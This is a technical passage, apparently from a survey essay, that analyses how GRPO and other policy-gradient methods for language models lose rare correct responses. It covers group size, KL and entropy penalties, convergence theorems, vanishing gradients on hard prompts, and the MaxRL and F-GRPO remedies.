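Plyusov and colleagues test the effect of group size on a softmax policy with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 are correct. One correct action starts with a probability of about 0.00047, and each of the other 9,999 with about 0.000063. The correct actions start with a combined probability of about 0.63. The simulation runs for 1,000 steps at group sizes from 2 to 131,072, with four random seeds per size.

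Retained positive mass starts at 1 and falls by the share of the initial correct probability that individual actions have lost, even if other correct actions have gained. The success rate rose at every group size, though slowly for small groups. Retained mass stayed high for small and very large groups but collapsed at intermediate sizes, where the policy became more accurate by concentrating on a fraction of the correct actions. Only N = 131,072 kept retained mass near 1 throughout. At that size, the chance that an update misses a given ordinary correct action is below one in a thousand, according to the formula.

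Since 9,999 of the correct actions start out equally likely, exact gradients would keep them equally likely, and the unequal losses among them must come from sampling. The speed of the collapse is less informative, because the simulation multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, where REINFORCE uses its log-probability. This leaves out the division by probability that partly offsets the bias towards frequent actions, so the simulated policy favours them more strongly than an ordinary policy gradient would. Plyusov and colleagues also warn against reading the boundaries of the collapse zone as predictions for language models.

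### Mazes with one solution

A second experiment removes competition between correct responses. Plyusov and colleagues trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to solve 17 × 17 mazes, and accepted only one sequence of moves as correct for each maze. With a single correct response, τ equals μ, so the tail-miss formula gives zero.

Pass@k at large k nevertheless often fell early in GRPO training before it recovered. After 20,000 steps, a model trained with groups of 8 solved 72.2% of held-out mazes with one attempt and 73.4% with 256, so the extra attempts helped very little. Final pass@256 was 67.3% with groups of 4, about 73% to 75% with groups of 8 to 64, and 76.9% with groups of 128, with no dip at intermediate sizes.

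The absence of a dip fits the formula, though mazes differ from the simulation in many other ways. The early fall in pass@k complicates its use as a test for lost alternatives. There were no alternatives to lose here, so pass@k must have fallen because training on some mazes made the model worse at others.

### Group size in a language model

Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, using GRPO at five group sizes. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows how much the negative log-likelihood rose for 1,263 correct responses that were unusually improbable under the original model. A larger number means that training made these responses less probable.

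| Group size | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

Pass@1 rises steadily with group size N, while pass@256 falls to a low at N = 8 and then partly recovers. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, pass@256 is also lowest at N = 8 and N = 16.

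This looks like the predicted pattern, but the tail-miss formula can account for only part of it. Swapping one correct method for another leaves pass@256 on a prompt unchanged. The last column is better evidence because it tracks rare correct responses directly, and it too is worst at N = 8. The size of the recovery is also hard to explain with the formula, because pass@256 is most sensitive to success rates around 0.004, and a group misses a class that rare 97% of the time at N = 8 and still 88% at N = 32.

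A control run points to the size of the updates as another cause. With groups of 8 and a learning rate about a third lower, pass@256 was 69.2%, close to the 70.1% for groups of 32, and pass@1 was slightly higher than before, at 37.8%. A lower learning rate does nothing to help a group of eight include a rare response. It does reduce the noise and the distance the policy moves, which suggests that these matter at least as much as the misses themselves. (Plyusov and colleagues' own remedy, F-GRPO, keeps the group size at 8 and gives less weight to prompts that the model usually gets right.)

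### Why infinite sampling appears harmless

Fan and colleagues also prove that training with infinitely many samples never suppresses a correct mode, their term for a distinct kind of correct response. This seems to contradict the earlier calculation in which B lost probability under exact gradients, which involve no sampling.

The theorem concerns the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective:

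$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{A(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

All correct responses have the same advantage, so their probabilities are all multiplied by the same factor. This factor is at least 1, because Z is an average of the exponentials and the correct responses have the largest exponential. In the example where B's probability fell, A started at 0.80, B at 0.02 and the wrong response at 0.18. With β = 1, the optimum has B at 0.0226, the same value that a natural gradient step of size 1 gave.

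The KL penalty has zero gradient at the reference model, so the first step of ordinary gradient ascent is the same as without the penalty, and B's probability falls. The penalty begins to raise B's probability again only once the policy has moved, and its effect on B's logit is multiplied by B's probability, so it is weak when B is rare. With exact gradients and enough steps, B would still recover, so the theorem's result about where training would end is consistent with the earlier calculation of how it gets there.

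Without the penalty, every policy that is always correct is equally good, so which one training reaches depends on the path it takes. Lochab et al. and Plyusov et al. both set β to zero in their main language-model runs.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) starts from the same optimum and concludes that finite sampling must be the reason correct modes disappear. This overlooks the exact gradient, which favours the larger mode whenever two modes are unequal. But the paper's simulations do show that a weak penalty helps little once groups are finite. The policy chose among 300 responses, and the simplest case had two correct modes of 20 responses each. The two modes started equally likely and drifted apart, generally further with smaller groups.

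A larger set of 900 runs, some with a smaller second mode, used groups of 8, 16 or 32 and KL penalties of 0.01 or 0.05. A mode counted as under-sampled when a group would contain, on average, fewer than one response from it. In 832 of the runs, a mode became under-sampled within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those modes rose back above the threshold in the next 200 updates.

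## How the imbalance grows as training proceeds

A single update widens the gap between two correct responses only slightly. But a response that gains probability then gets a larger update to its logit, which raises its probability again. The size of the gap depends on how long this loop runs and how the advantages change during that time.

### The log-ratio of two responses

The theorem of Sinha and colleagues gives the rate at which the log-ratio of two responses changes under exact gradients: $p_iA_i - p_jA_j$ per unit of time t, where t is the number of updates times the learning rate. If both responses are correct and the success rate is p, both advantages equal 1 − p and

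$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (1-p)(p_i-p_j).$$

As training proceeds, the difference $p_i-p_j$ grows, which speeds up the divergence, but the other factor, the failure rate 1 − p, shrinks, which slows it down.

Sinha and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the ratio grows exponentially. They reason that the log-ratio rises linearly once one outcome is ahead, and faster as that outcome's probability increases. Lochab and colleagues likewise describe a drift that accelerates as the gap widens. Both groups treat the advantage of a correct response as constant, but it falls to zero as the model stops failing.

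### Logarithmic growth

In the earlier example, the correct responses have probabilities 0.20 and 0.02 and the one wrong response has probability 0.78, so the log-ratio initially rises at 0.78 × 0.18 ≈ 0.14 per unit of time. For comparison, the last column of the table shows what the ratio would be if that rate stayed constant.

| Time t | A | B | Wrong | Ratio of A to B | Ratio at a constant rate |
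|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.0200 | 0.780 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.884 | 0.0171 | 0.099 | 52 | 41 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0043 | 0.0055 | 228 | 12.5 million |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 | 750 | about 10⁶² |
| 10,000 | 0.9995 | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 2,380 | about 10⁶¹¹ |

At first the ratio grows faster than it would at a constant rate. The log-ratio's rate of change peaks at about 0.22 near t = 3, when A has roughly half the probability, and then falls.

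The late behaviour follows from a short calculation. Write w for the failure rate, 1 − p. Once A has nearly all the probability, its logit rises at a rate of about w and the wrong response's logit falls at about the same rate. The success rate grows at the sum of the squared logit rates, so

$$\dot w \approx -2w^2, \qquad w \approx \frac{1}{2t}, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} \approx w \approx \frac{1}{2t}.$$

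Integrating gives a log-ratio of about ½ log t plus a constant. The ratio therefore grows like √t, so training ten times as long multiplies it by about 3.2. If the failures are spread over many different wrong responses, their logits hardly move, w falls like 1/t, and the ratio grows in proportion to t, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct response in a very large group has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). This shrinks more slowly than 1 − p, and in the case with one wrong response the ratio grows like t instead of √t. With groups of ordinary size, most groups late in training are entirely correct and produce no update, so the average signal again shrinks in proportion to 1 − p and the ratio grows like √t.

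Sinha and colleagues are right that, with exact gradients and unlimited time, A ends up with all the probability, but they are wrong about how fast this happens. Late in training, the gap widens only as fast as the model eliminates its remaining failures. With one wrong response, a hundredfold fall in the failure rate makes the ratio about ten times larger.

Training raises B's logit very little. Two equally rewarded responses have the same advantage, so $\dot z_A/p_A = \dot z_B/p_B$, which implies that $e^{-z_B}-e^{-z_A}$ stays constant. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, this constant is 1/0.02 − 1/0.20 = 45. A's logit rises without limit, but $e^{-z_B}$ cannot fall below 45, so B's logit can rise by at most ln(50/45), about 0.105. The model still draws B occasionally late in training, but a correct response then has an advantage close to zero, so the draw barely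 raises B's logit.

### Many equally good endpoints

All policies that are always correct have the same expected return, so the objective does not determine which of them this process ends at. Lochab and colleagues prove that each one is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero because every response the policy can produce has zero advantage. The endpoint therefore depends on the training dynamics, and sampling noise can determine the outcome between equals, as in the experiment with the cat labels.

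Lochab and colleagues compare the process to an urn whose contents change according to the colours drawn. In the classic version, Pólya's urn, someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Each colour's expected share stays constant, and the urn usually settles at some mixture of colours. A softmax policy gradient favours the leader more strongly, because the log-ratio fluctuates but drifts upwards on average.

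### The corner trap

When rewards differ, the loop can also favour the wrong option. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the three-armed bandit (a single decision with three options) that Mei and Osband later reused. The rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best option started with a probability of 0.01 and the second-best with 0.05, the policy took over 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best option. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations.

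The policy starts by moving from the worst option to the second. Once the second option has nearly all the probability, the policy is near what the literature calls a suboptimal corner, and the logit rates are approximately

$$\dot z_1 \approx 0.1\,p_1, \qquad \dot z_2 \approx 0.8\,p_3 - 0.1\,p_1.$$

The best option has an advantage of about 0.1, but its update is small because the advantage is multiplied by the option's small probability. The worst option pulls the average reward below 0.9, which gives the second option a positive advantage. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. The best option gains on the second only when $p_1 > 4p_3$, so the worst option must first become less than a quarter as likely as the best one. In general, the threshold for $p_1/p_3$ is $(r_2-r_3)/(2(r_1-r_2))$, which increases as the top two rewards get closer.

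Even after the worst option's probability has fallen to almost zero, the best option gains on the second-best slowly. The log-ratio of their probabilities rises at only about $0.2\,p_1$ per unit of time, where $p_1$ is the probability of the best option. Starting from $p_1$ = 0.005, at the paper's learning rate of 0.4, the best option needs more than 2,500 further iterations to reach a probability of one half.

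Rewards of 0 and 1 rule out this particular trap, because a response with reward 0 can never have a positive advantage. Partial credit could bring it back, for instance if the reward is the fraction of tests a program passes. The trap could also return when the model chooses between general approaches, if a common approach leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and a rarer one always does.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

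Despite the trap, exact softmax policy gradients do eventually reach the best option. With a learning rate of 0.4 and a single best option, Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in expected return after t updates is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t},$$

where c is the lowest probability that the best option ever has during training. This is the O(1/t) guarantee that later papers cite, and most of the difficulty is hidden in c. In the three-armed example, c is at most 0.01, so the bound is at least 10,000/t. Since the shortfall can never exceed 0.9 anyway, the bound is uninformative for the first 10,000 updates. Starting from equal probabilities for K options gives a bound of 5K²/t, which is no help when the options are all the texts that a language model could write.

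This kind of proof can't avoid the dependence on c, because it requires the gradient to be large whenever the policy is far from optimal, and the gradient can shrink in proportion to the best option's probability. In an example from Mei and colleagues, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and the best option has probability 2ε. The expected reward is close to 1 below the maximum, but the length of the gradient is at most 3ε.

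They also prove that the shortfall is eventually at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the difference between the two highest rewards. This lower bound gives a separate proof that the ratio cannot grow exponentially when one option is best, because the shortfall would then shrink exponentially.

When several options tie for best, c becomes their combined probability. The theorem then guarantees that the success rate approaches 1, but guarantees nothing about any individual correct response, so B's probability can still decline towards zero.

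Training can take far longer on tasks with many successive decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a task with at most three actions per state, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With exact gradients and equal initial action probabilities, reaching even moderate accuracy takes at least as many updates as the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task.

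The construction is a chain of key states with delayed rewards. Learning at each key state takes roughly the time needed two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5, so over twenty states the exponents multiply to about 58. This is a deliberate worst case with separate parameters for every state, so it can't be used to predict training times for language models. But it shows that a guarantee of eventual convergence can be worthless in practice, even without sampling noise.

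### When sampling noise locks in a choice

With exact gradients, a policy that almost always picks a poor option eventually moves away from it, but with sampled gradients, some methods may never do so. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this using the natural policy gradient on two options with rewards of 1 and 0. After each draw, the method changes the logit of the drawn option a by the learning rate times (r − b)/π(a), where r is the reward, b is the baseline and π(a) is the probability of drawing a.

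With a baseline of −1, even the worthless option has a positive advantage, so each draw of it makes it more likely to be drawn again. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three increasing learning rates, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs converged to the worthless option. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour and prove that the policy has a positive probability of choosing the worthless option forever.

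Variance does not explain the effect. Raising the variance-minimising baseline by a fixed amount produces the same variance as lowering it by that amount, but the results differ. On a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, while some runs with the lower one converged to the second-best. Some runs with the variance-minimising baseline also failed to reach the best option. A low baseline makes whatever option the policy samples more likely, whereas a high one makes mediocre options less likely when they are sampled.

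Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn this into a measurable property. Suppose a run draws the same option a every time. The chance that it never draws anything else is the product of π(a) over all steps. Two examples show where the boundary lies:

- If the other options' combined probability falls as 1/(t + 1), the product after T draws is 1/(T + 1), which tends to zero. Sooner or later the run draws something else.
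- If it falls as 1/(t + 1)², the product tends to 1/2. Half of all runs never draw anything else.

The committal rate is the exponent in this decay, meaning the largest α for which the other options' probability falls at least as fast as 1/t^α while the run draws only a. A method that is certain to reach the best option must have a committal rate of at most 1 for every worse option. When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the ordinary softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1, because the factor 1 − π(a) in its update shrinks as the policy concentrates. The sampled natural gradient adds at least a fixed amount to a's logit at every step, so its rate is infinite and it can commit permanently to a worse option.

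This makes the natural gradient less appealing. With exact gradients, it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded options and converges exponentially fast. With gradients estimated from samples, some methods cannot both be certain to reach the best option and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t. Mei and colleagues prove this for methods that commit as fast to some worse option as to the best one, and for which drawing the best option is never harmful.

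*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the sampled natural gradient converges to the best option with probability 1 when the policy's expected reward is subtracted as a baseline. When the policy is concentrated on option a, the baseline is close to a's reward, so a's advantage is at most 1 − π(a). Over t repeated draws, a's logit then grows like log t instead of t, and the committal rate drops to 1. The variance is unbounded with or without this baseline, so the improvement comes from smaller steps towards the leading option.

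Escape can still take a very long time. In one of the paper's simulations, the policy chose among 20 options with noisy rewards and started with 88% of its probability on an option worth 0.95. It took about 8 million iterations to move to the best option, worth 0.97.

GRPO's group mean is even more conservative. A group of identical responses produces no update, so repeatedly drawing one response can't strengthen it. This prevents lock-in through an unbroken run of identical draws. However, a low committal rate doesn't guarantee progress, since a method that never updates also has a rate of 0.

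These results assume a single best option, so they do not show that a rare response will survive if it is only as good as a common one. Lochab and colleagues argue that such a response cannot recover once its probability is far below 1/N, where N is the group size. At a probability of 0.0001, the model still draws it in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight. The loss is permanent in practice because training ends before the response can recover, or because the prompt has become so easy that drawing it has almost no effect.

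### When penalties stop the loop

A KL penalty of strength β changes the calculation by replacing each reward $r_i$ with

$$r_i - \beta\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}.$$

With the penalty, a correct response whose probability has risen above its value under the reference model receives less reward than an equally correct response whose probability has fallen. At the optimum, the ratios between the probabilities of correct responses are the same as under the reference model, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives. The penalty stops the feedback loop and eventually reverses it, but it does not make a correct response that was rare under the reference model more common relative to other correct responses.

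With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the optimal policy gives response $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\tau}$, where $r_i$ is its reward, so all correct responses end up equally probable, whatever their starting probabilities. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradients converge to this optimum exponentially fast. This contradicts Sinha and colleagues' claim that regularisation only delays collapse, at least when gradients are exact and every option has its own logit.

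The drawback is that wrong responses also keep some probability, each being $e^{-1/\tau}$ times as probable as a correct one. With a million wrong responses for every correct one, a success rate of 50% requires τ to be about 0.072, and 99% requires about 0.054. Since $e^{-1/\tau}$ is always positive, even a very small bonus leaves wrong responses with some probability. Lochab and colleagues state that a sufficiently small bonus leaves them with none, but their proof underestimates the entropy gained by moving a tiny probability ε to an unused response. That gain is about ε log(1/ε), which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε when ε is small enough.

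Like the KL penalty, the entropy bonus acts weakly on rare responses. It changes logit i at the rate

$$-\tau\,p_i(\log p_i + H),$$

where H is the policy's entropy. The factor $p_i$ appears here too, a point that Lochab and colleagues make against using entropy to rescue rare solutions. Suppose the failure rate is 0.01, all of it on one wrong response. If A has probability 0.90 and B has 0.09, a bonus of τ = 0.02 is just enough to stop the gap between them from widening. If B has already fallen to 0.001 and A has risen to 0.989, it takes τ = 0.17. A weaker bonus still wins in the end, because the push from the reward fades with the failure rate, but B may be very rare by then. The exponential convergence rate has the same weakness, since it depends on τ times the smallest probability of any option.

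*Rate or Fate?* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the KL penalty. It models the penalty as pulling the total probability p of bad responses back towards its reference value, and finds that any positive coefficient β prevents complete collapse. In its equation, the penalty term has one factor of p(1 − p) and the reward term has two, so the penalty becomes relatively stronger as p approaches 0 or 1. An ordinary gradient on the logits would give both terms two factors. The policy would still have an equilibrium short of complete collapse, but would return to it more slowly.

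### Reward gaps and weak penalties

If two responses differ in reward by Δ, the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For Δ = 0.1, this factor is 2.7 when β = 0.1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.01. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves the general version for strategies, defined as groups of responses whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together during training updates. Once the gap between the two best strategies is large enough relative to β, the optimum concentrates almost entirely on the best one. The same holds for a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL.

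It may seem that this can't matter for verifiable rewards, since all correct responses earn 1. But strategies can differ in how often they succeed. Suppose one method leads to a correct answer in 90% of attempts and another in 60%, and β = 0.05. The consequence depends on what the model can learn:

- If it can raise the probability of correct attempts within each method, the optimum multiplies the ratio between the methods by only about 1.5, the ratio of their success rates.
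- If it can only choose between the methods, without executing either of them better, the gap is 0.3 and the optimum multiplies the ratio by $e^6$, about 400.

Huang and colleagues' theorem describes the second case, because it gives each strategy a fixed reward. Real training probably falls between the two cases, since models get better at carrying out a method.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a related problem when a model cannot represent the ideal optimum. A language model can easily write the same valid answer every time, since it only has to make one token probable at each step, but spreading probability over all the valid answers, and only those, is much harder. Suppose the best diverse policy the model can represent succeeds 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1.4 from the reference model. A collapsed policy always writes one correct answer, which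 had probability $e^{-40}$ under the reference model, so its divergence is 40.

| β | Diverse policy: 0.95 − 1.4β | Collapsed policy: 1 − 40β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.936 | 0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.96 |

The diverse policy scores higher with the stronger KL penalty, but the collapsed policy scores higher with the weaker one. A weak penalty can thus favour the collapse it was supposed to prevent, even though all correct answers have the same reward.

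Some training procedures also weaken the penalty by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, if training reaches the optimum each time, k rounds with penalty β end at the same policy as one round with penalty β/k. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore multiply the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{10}$, compared with $e$ for one round. Responses with equal rewards would keep their original ratio at the optimum, but real training usually stops before reaching it. If one correct response has gained probability relative to another by then, the new reference model includes that change, and the penalty no longer counteracts it.

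## Why hard prompts receive less of the update

The calculations so far concern competing responses to a single prompt, but a training batch contains many prompts, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The gradient of the average reward is the average of the prompts' gradients, so a prompt with a small gradient has little influence on the update. A prompt that the model rarely solves tends to have a small gradient, much as a rare correct response contributes little to the gradient for a single prompt.

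### One weight per prompt

For rewards of 0 and 1, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the expected gradients of several training methods in the same form:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,w(p_x)\,\nabla p_x\,\big],$$

where $p_x$ is the success rate on prompt x. The methods differ only in the weight w. Expected return has w = 1. In very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives $w = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Maximum likelihood, the usual objective of supervised learning, increases the average of log p instead of the average of p. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, its weight is 1/p.

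The size of a prompt's gradient depends on both the weight w(p) and ∇p, which also depends on p. In the simplest case, a prompt has a single logit, the log-odds of success. Then ∇p has size p(1 − p), and the whole gradient has size w(p) · p(1 − p). Some papers instead write the gradient as p · w(p) · ∇log p, where ∇log p has size 1 − p in the single-logit case.

| Quantity | Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
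|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on ∇p | Expected return | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | GRPO | 10.05 | 2 | 3.33 | 10.05 |
| | Maximum likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Coefficient on ∇log p | Expected return | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| | GRPO | 0.10 | 1 | 3 | 9.95 |
| | Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the gradient, one logit | Expected return | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| | GRPO | 0.0995 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0995 |
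| | Maximum likelihood | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Under expected return, a prompt with a 1% success rate has a gradient 25 times smaller than one with a 50% success rate. GRPO reduces this gap to a factor of five, and maximum likelihood gives the 1% prompt the larger gradient. A prompt with a 99% success rate also has a small gradient under all three objectives, but the model has almost nothing left to learn from it.

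The second and third blocks of the table are easy to confuse. When a classifier is trained by policy gradient, an image it gets right 99% of the time produces a gradient about 25 times smaller than one it gets right 50% of the time, because ∇log p is close to zero for the first image. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, claims that the first image gets more of the gradient. That is true of the coefficient on ∇log p, which is 0.99 for the first image and 0.5 for the second, but not of the gradient itself. The ratio is nearly the same when the classifier chooses among ten digits instead of two outcomes.

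For the same reason, the self-reinforcing loop Osband describes, in which a prompt's gradient grows as the model improves on it, holds only up to a success rate of one half. Below that point, a prompt the model solves 1% of the time gets a smaller gradient than one it solves 10% of the time.

### Vanishing gradients

A small gradient matters because the model needs many updates to escape it. With exact gradients and one logit per prompt, the log-odds rise at the rate in the last block of the table. Integrating gives the time needed to reach a 50% success rate, where time is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate:

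| Starting success rate | Expected return | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 7.9 |

When p is small, the time grows like 1/p under expected return, like 1/√p under GRPO and only like log(1/p) under maximum likelihood.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, found the same separation before GRPO existed. They proved that a prompt's expected gradient has length at most

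$$6\,L\,G\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where L is the response length in tokens, G measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the model. If nearly all the responses that the model is likely to write earn the same reward, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if that reward is terrible. In a simplified linear model, the learning time was at least of order 1/σ² for reinforcement learning, but only of order log(1/σ) for supervised training on correct answers. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ² is p(1 − p), so these are the first and last columns of the table.

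Rare successes are also hard to sample, which could have explained the slow learning. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a single label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not one of those the model had been trained to favour. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. The Adam optimiser didn't help, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and leaves a hard example's share as small as before.

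In their text generation experiments with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base, three of seven datasets contained many prompts whose reward was low and hardly varied. On one of these datasets, NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the entropy bonus did not improve it. Adding a supervised phase beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps, still achieved 96% of that reward.

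These models are long outdated, but current training pipelines still tend to include a supervised phase before reinforcement learning. GRPO's division by σ addresses part of the problem by making the one-logit gradient proportional to σ instead of σ², but it doesn't help when every response in the group fails.

### Learning one task at a time

Slow learning on a hard prompt is worse if updates for easier prompts undo the progress. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studied this with two tasks that each required a different one of two actions. Each task had its own parameter, and both shared a third that favoured one action over the other. An update that helped one task through the shared parameter therefore hurt the other.

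If the tasks have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $a_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, exact policy gradients give

$$\dot p_1 = 2a_1^2 - a_1a_2, \qquad \dot p_2 = 2a_2^2 - a_1a_2.$$

Suppose the first task has a success rate of 0.05 and the second 0.5. Then $p_2$ rises at a rate of 0.113 while $p_1$ falls at 0.007. The first task's success rate keeps falling until the second task is nearly solved and the second task's gradient fades. By then the first task's success rate may be far below where it started, which makes its gradient even smaller, and the total reward stays on a long plateau.

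Supervised learning on the same two tasks has the same conflict over the shared parameter, but the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ becomes $1-p_i$. From the same starting point, $p_1$ now rises at a rate of 0.067. Schaul and colleagues prove that this version has no plateaus. Plateaus therefore require both that the tasks compete for shared parameters and that poor performance on a task slows learning on it. Using separate networks removes the first condition, while either supervised learning or sampling actions uniformly at random removes the second.

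With eight competing tasks, the model typically learned about three before its first plateau. It then learned most of the others one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

Language models share nearly all their parameters between prompts, so an update on one prompt can help or hurt performance on others. In Decugis and colleagues' training runs on software engineering tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.74 on the training prompts and from 0.44 to 0.77 on benchmark tasks outside the training set. Most of the improvement on a given prompt therefore came from updates on other prompts. In such a run, the success rate on a hard prompt can rise even when the prompt's own gradient is negligible, and plateaus like those Schaul and colleagues describe are less likely.

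### Dividing by the number of successes

Maximum likelihood would give hard prompts the weight they lack, but nobody can compute log p for a language model, since p is a sum over every possible correct response. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes an approximation called MaxRL. It starts from the expansion

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

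Expected return keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter most when p is small.

The estimator is simpler than the expansion. Where REINFORCE divides the summed scores of the successful responses by the group size N, MaxRL divides them by the number of successes K, and makes no update if K = 0. This works because ∇log p equals the average score of a correct response, so any group with at least one success gives an unbiased estimate of it. A group has at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and the expected update is therefore

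$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\,\nabla\log p = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

This is exactly the gradient of the expansion cut off after N terms. With a success rate of p = 0.01 and groups of N = 8 responses, the weight is about 7.7, compared with 100 under maximum likelihood. Only 7.7% of such groups contain a success, and rescaling cannot produce a signal from the rest. Reaching 90% of the maximum-likelihood weight at this success rate would take groups of about 230 responses. Increasing the group size therefore changes the objective, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

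The practical version also subtracts a baseline, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group mean. If one response in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO and 0.875 when the mean is subtracted without dividing. Because the algorithm skips the baseline for groups with no success, it follows the expansion to N − 1 terms instead of N, which lowers the weight in the example to 6.8.

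The paper first tests MaxRL on ImageNet, a set of labelled images, where it can be compared with exact maximum likelihood. A classifier that was told only whether its sampled label was correct made almost no progress under REINFORCE, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training.

In a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 responses per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. With a small language model trained for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, while MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them after about 30.

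The most relevant test trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps, using 16 responses per prompt. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL also had a higher pass@k at large k than both the GRPO model and the original model. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, users would need 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples from the GRPO model as from the MaxRL model to get the same coverage.

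Despite these gains, 1/p is not necessarily the best weight. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) extends MaxRL to weights of the form $p^{-s}$, where s = 0 gives expected return and s = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and derives an unbiased estimator for a truncated version of each. Each estimator multiplies the average score of the successful responses by a factor that depends on s and the number of successes. For one success in a group of eight, the factor is 0.125 at s = 0, 0.39 at s = 0.5, 1 at s = 1 and 4.5 at s = 2. When all eight succeed, it is 1 for every s.

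The variance grows with the square of this scale, and an average over one success is already the noisiest. Zheng also points out that a fair comparison should hold the length of the update fixed, because a larger weight otherwise acts partly as a higher learning rate. Under that condition, the best exponent depends on the metric, the noise and how easily each prompt's success rate can change. If the metric is average success after one small step, expected return is the best choice by definition, and favouring hard prompts helps only over a longer run.

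### Giving easy prompts less weight

F-GRPO, the method of Plyusov and colleagues, starts from the other end. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$(1-\hat p)^{\gamma},$$

where $\hat p$ is the fraction of successes in the group and γ is usually 0.5. The idea comes from the focal loss, which does the same for easy examples in image recognition. In very large groups, γ = 0.5 cancels one of the factors in GRPO's weight and leaves $1/\sqrt p$, which is Zheng's family with s = 0.5.

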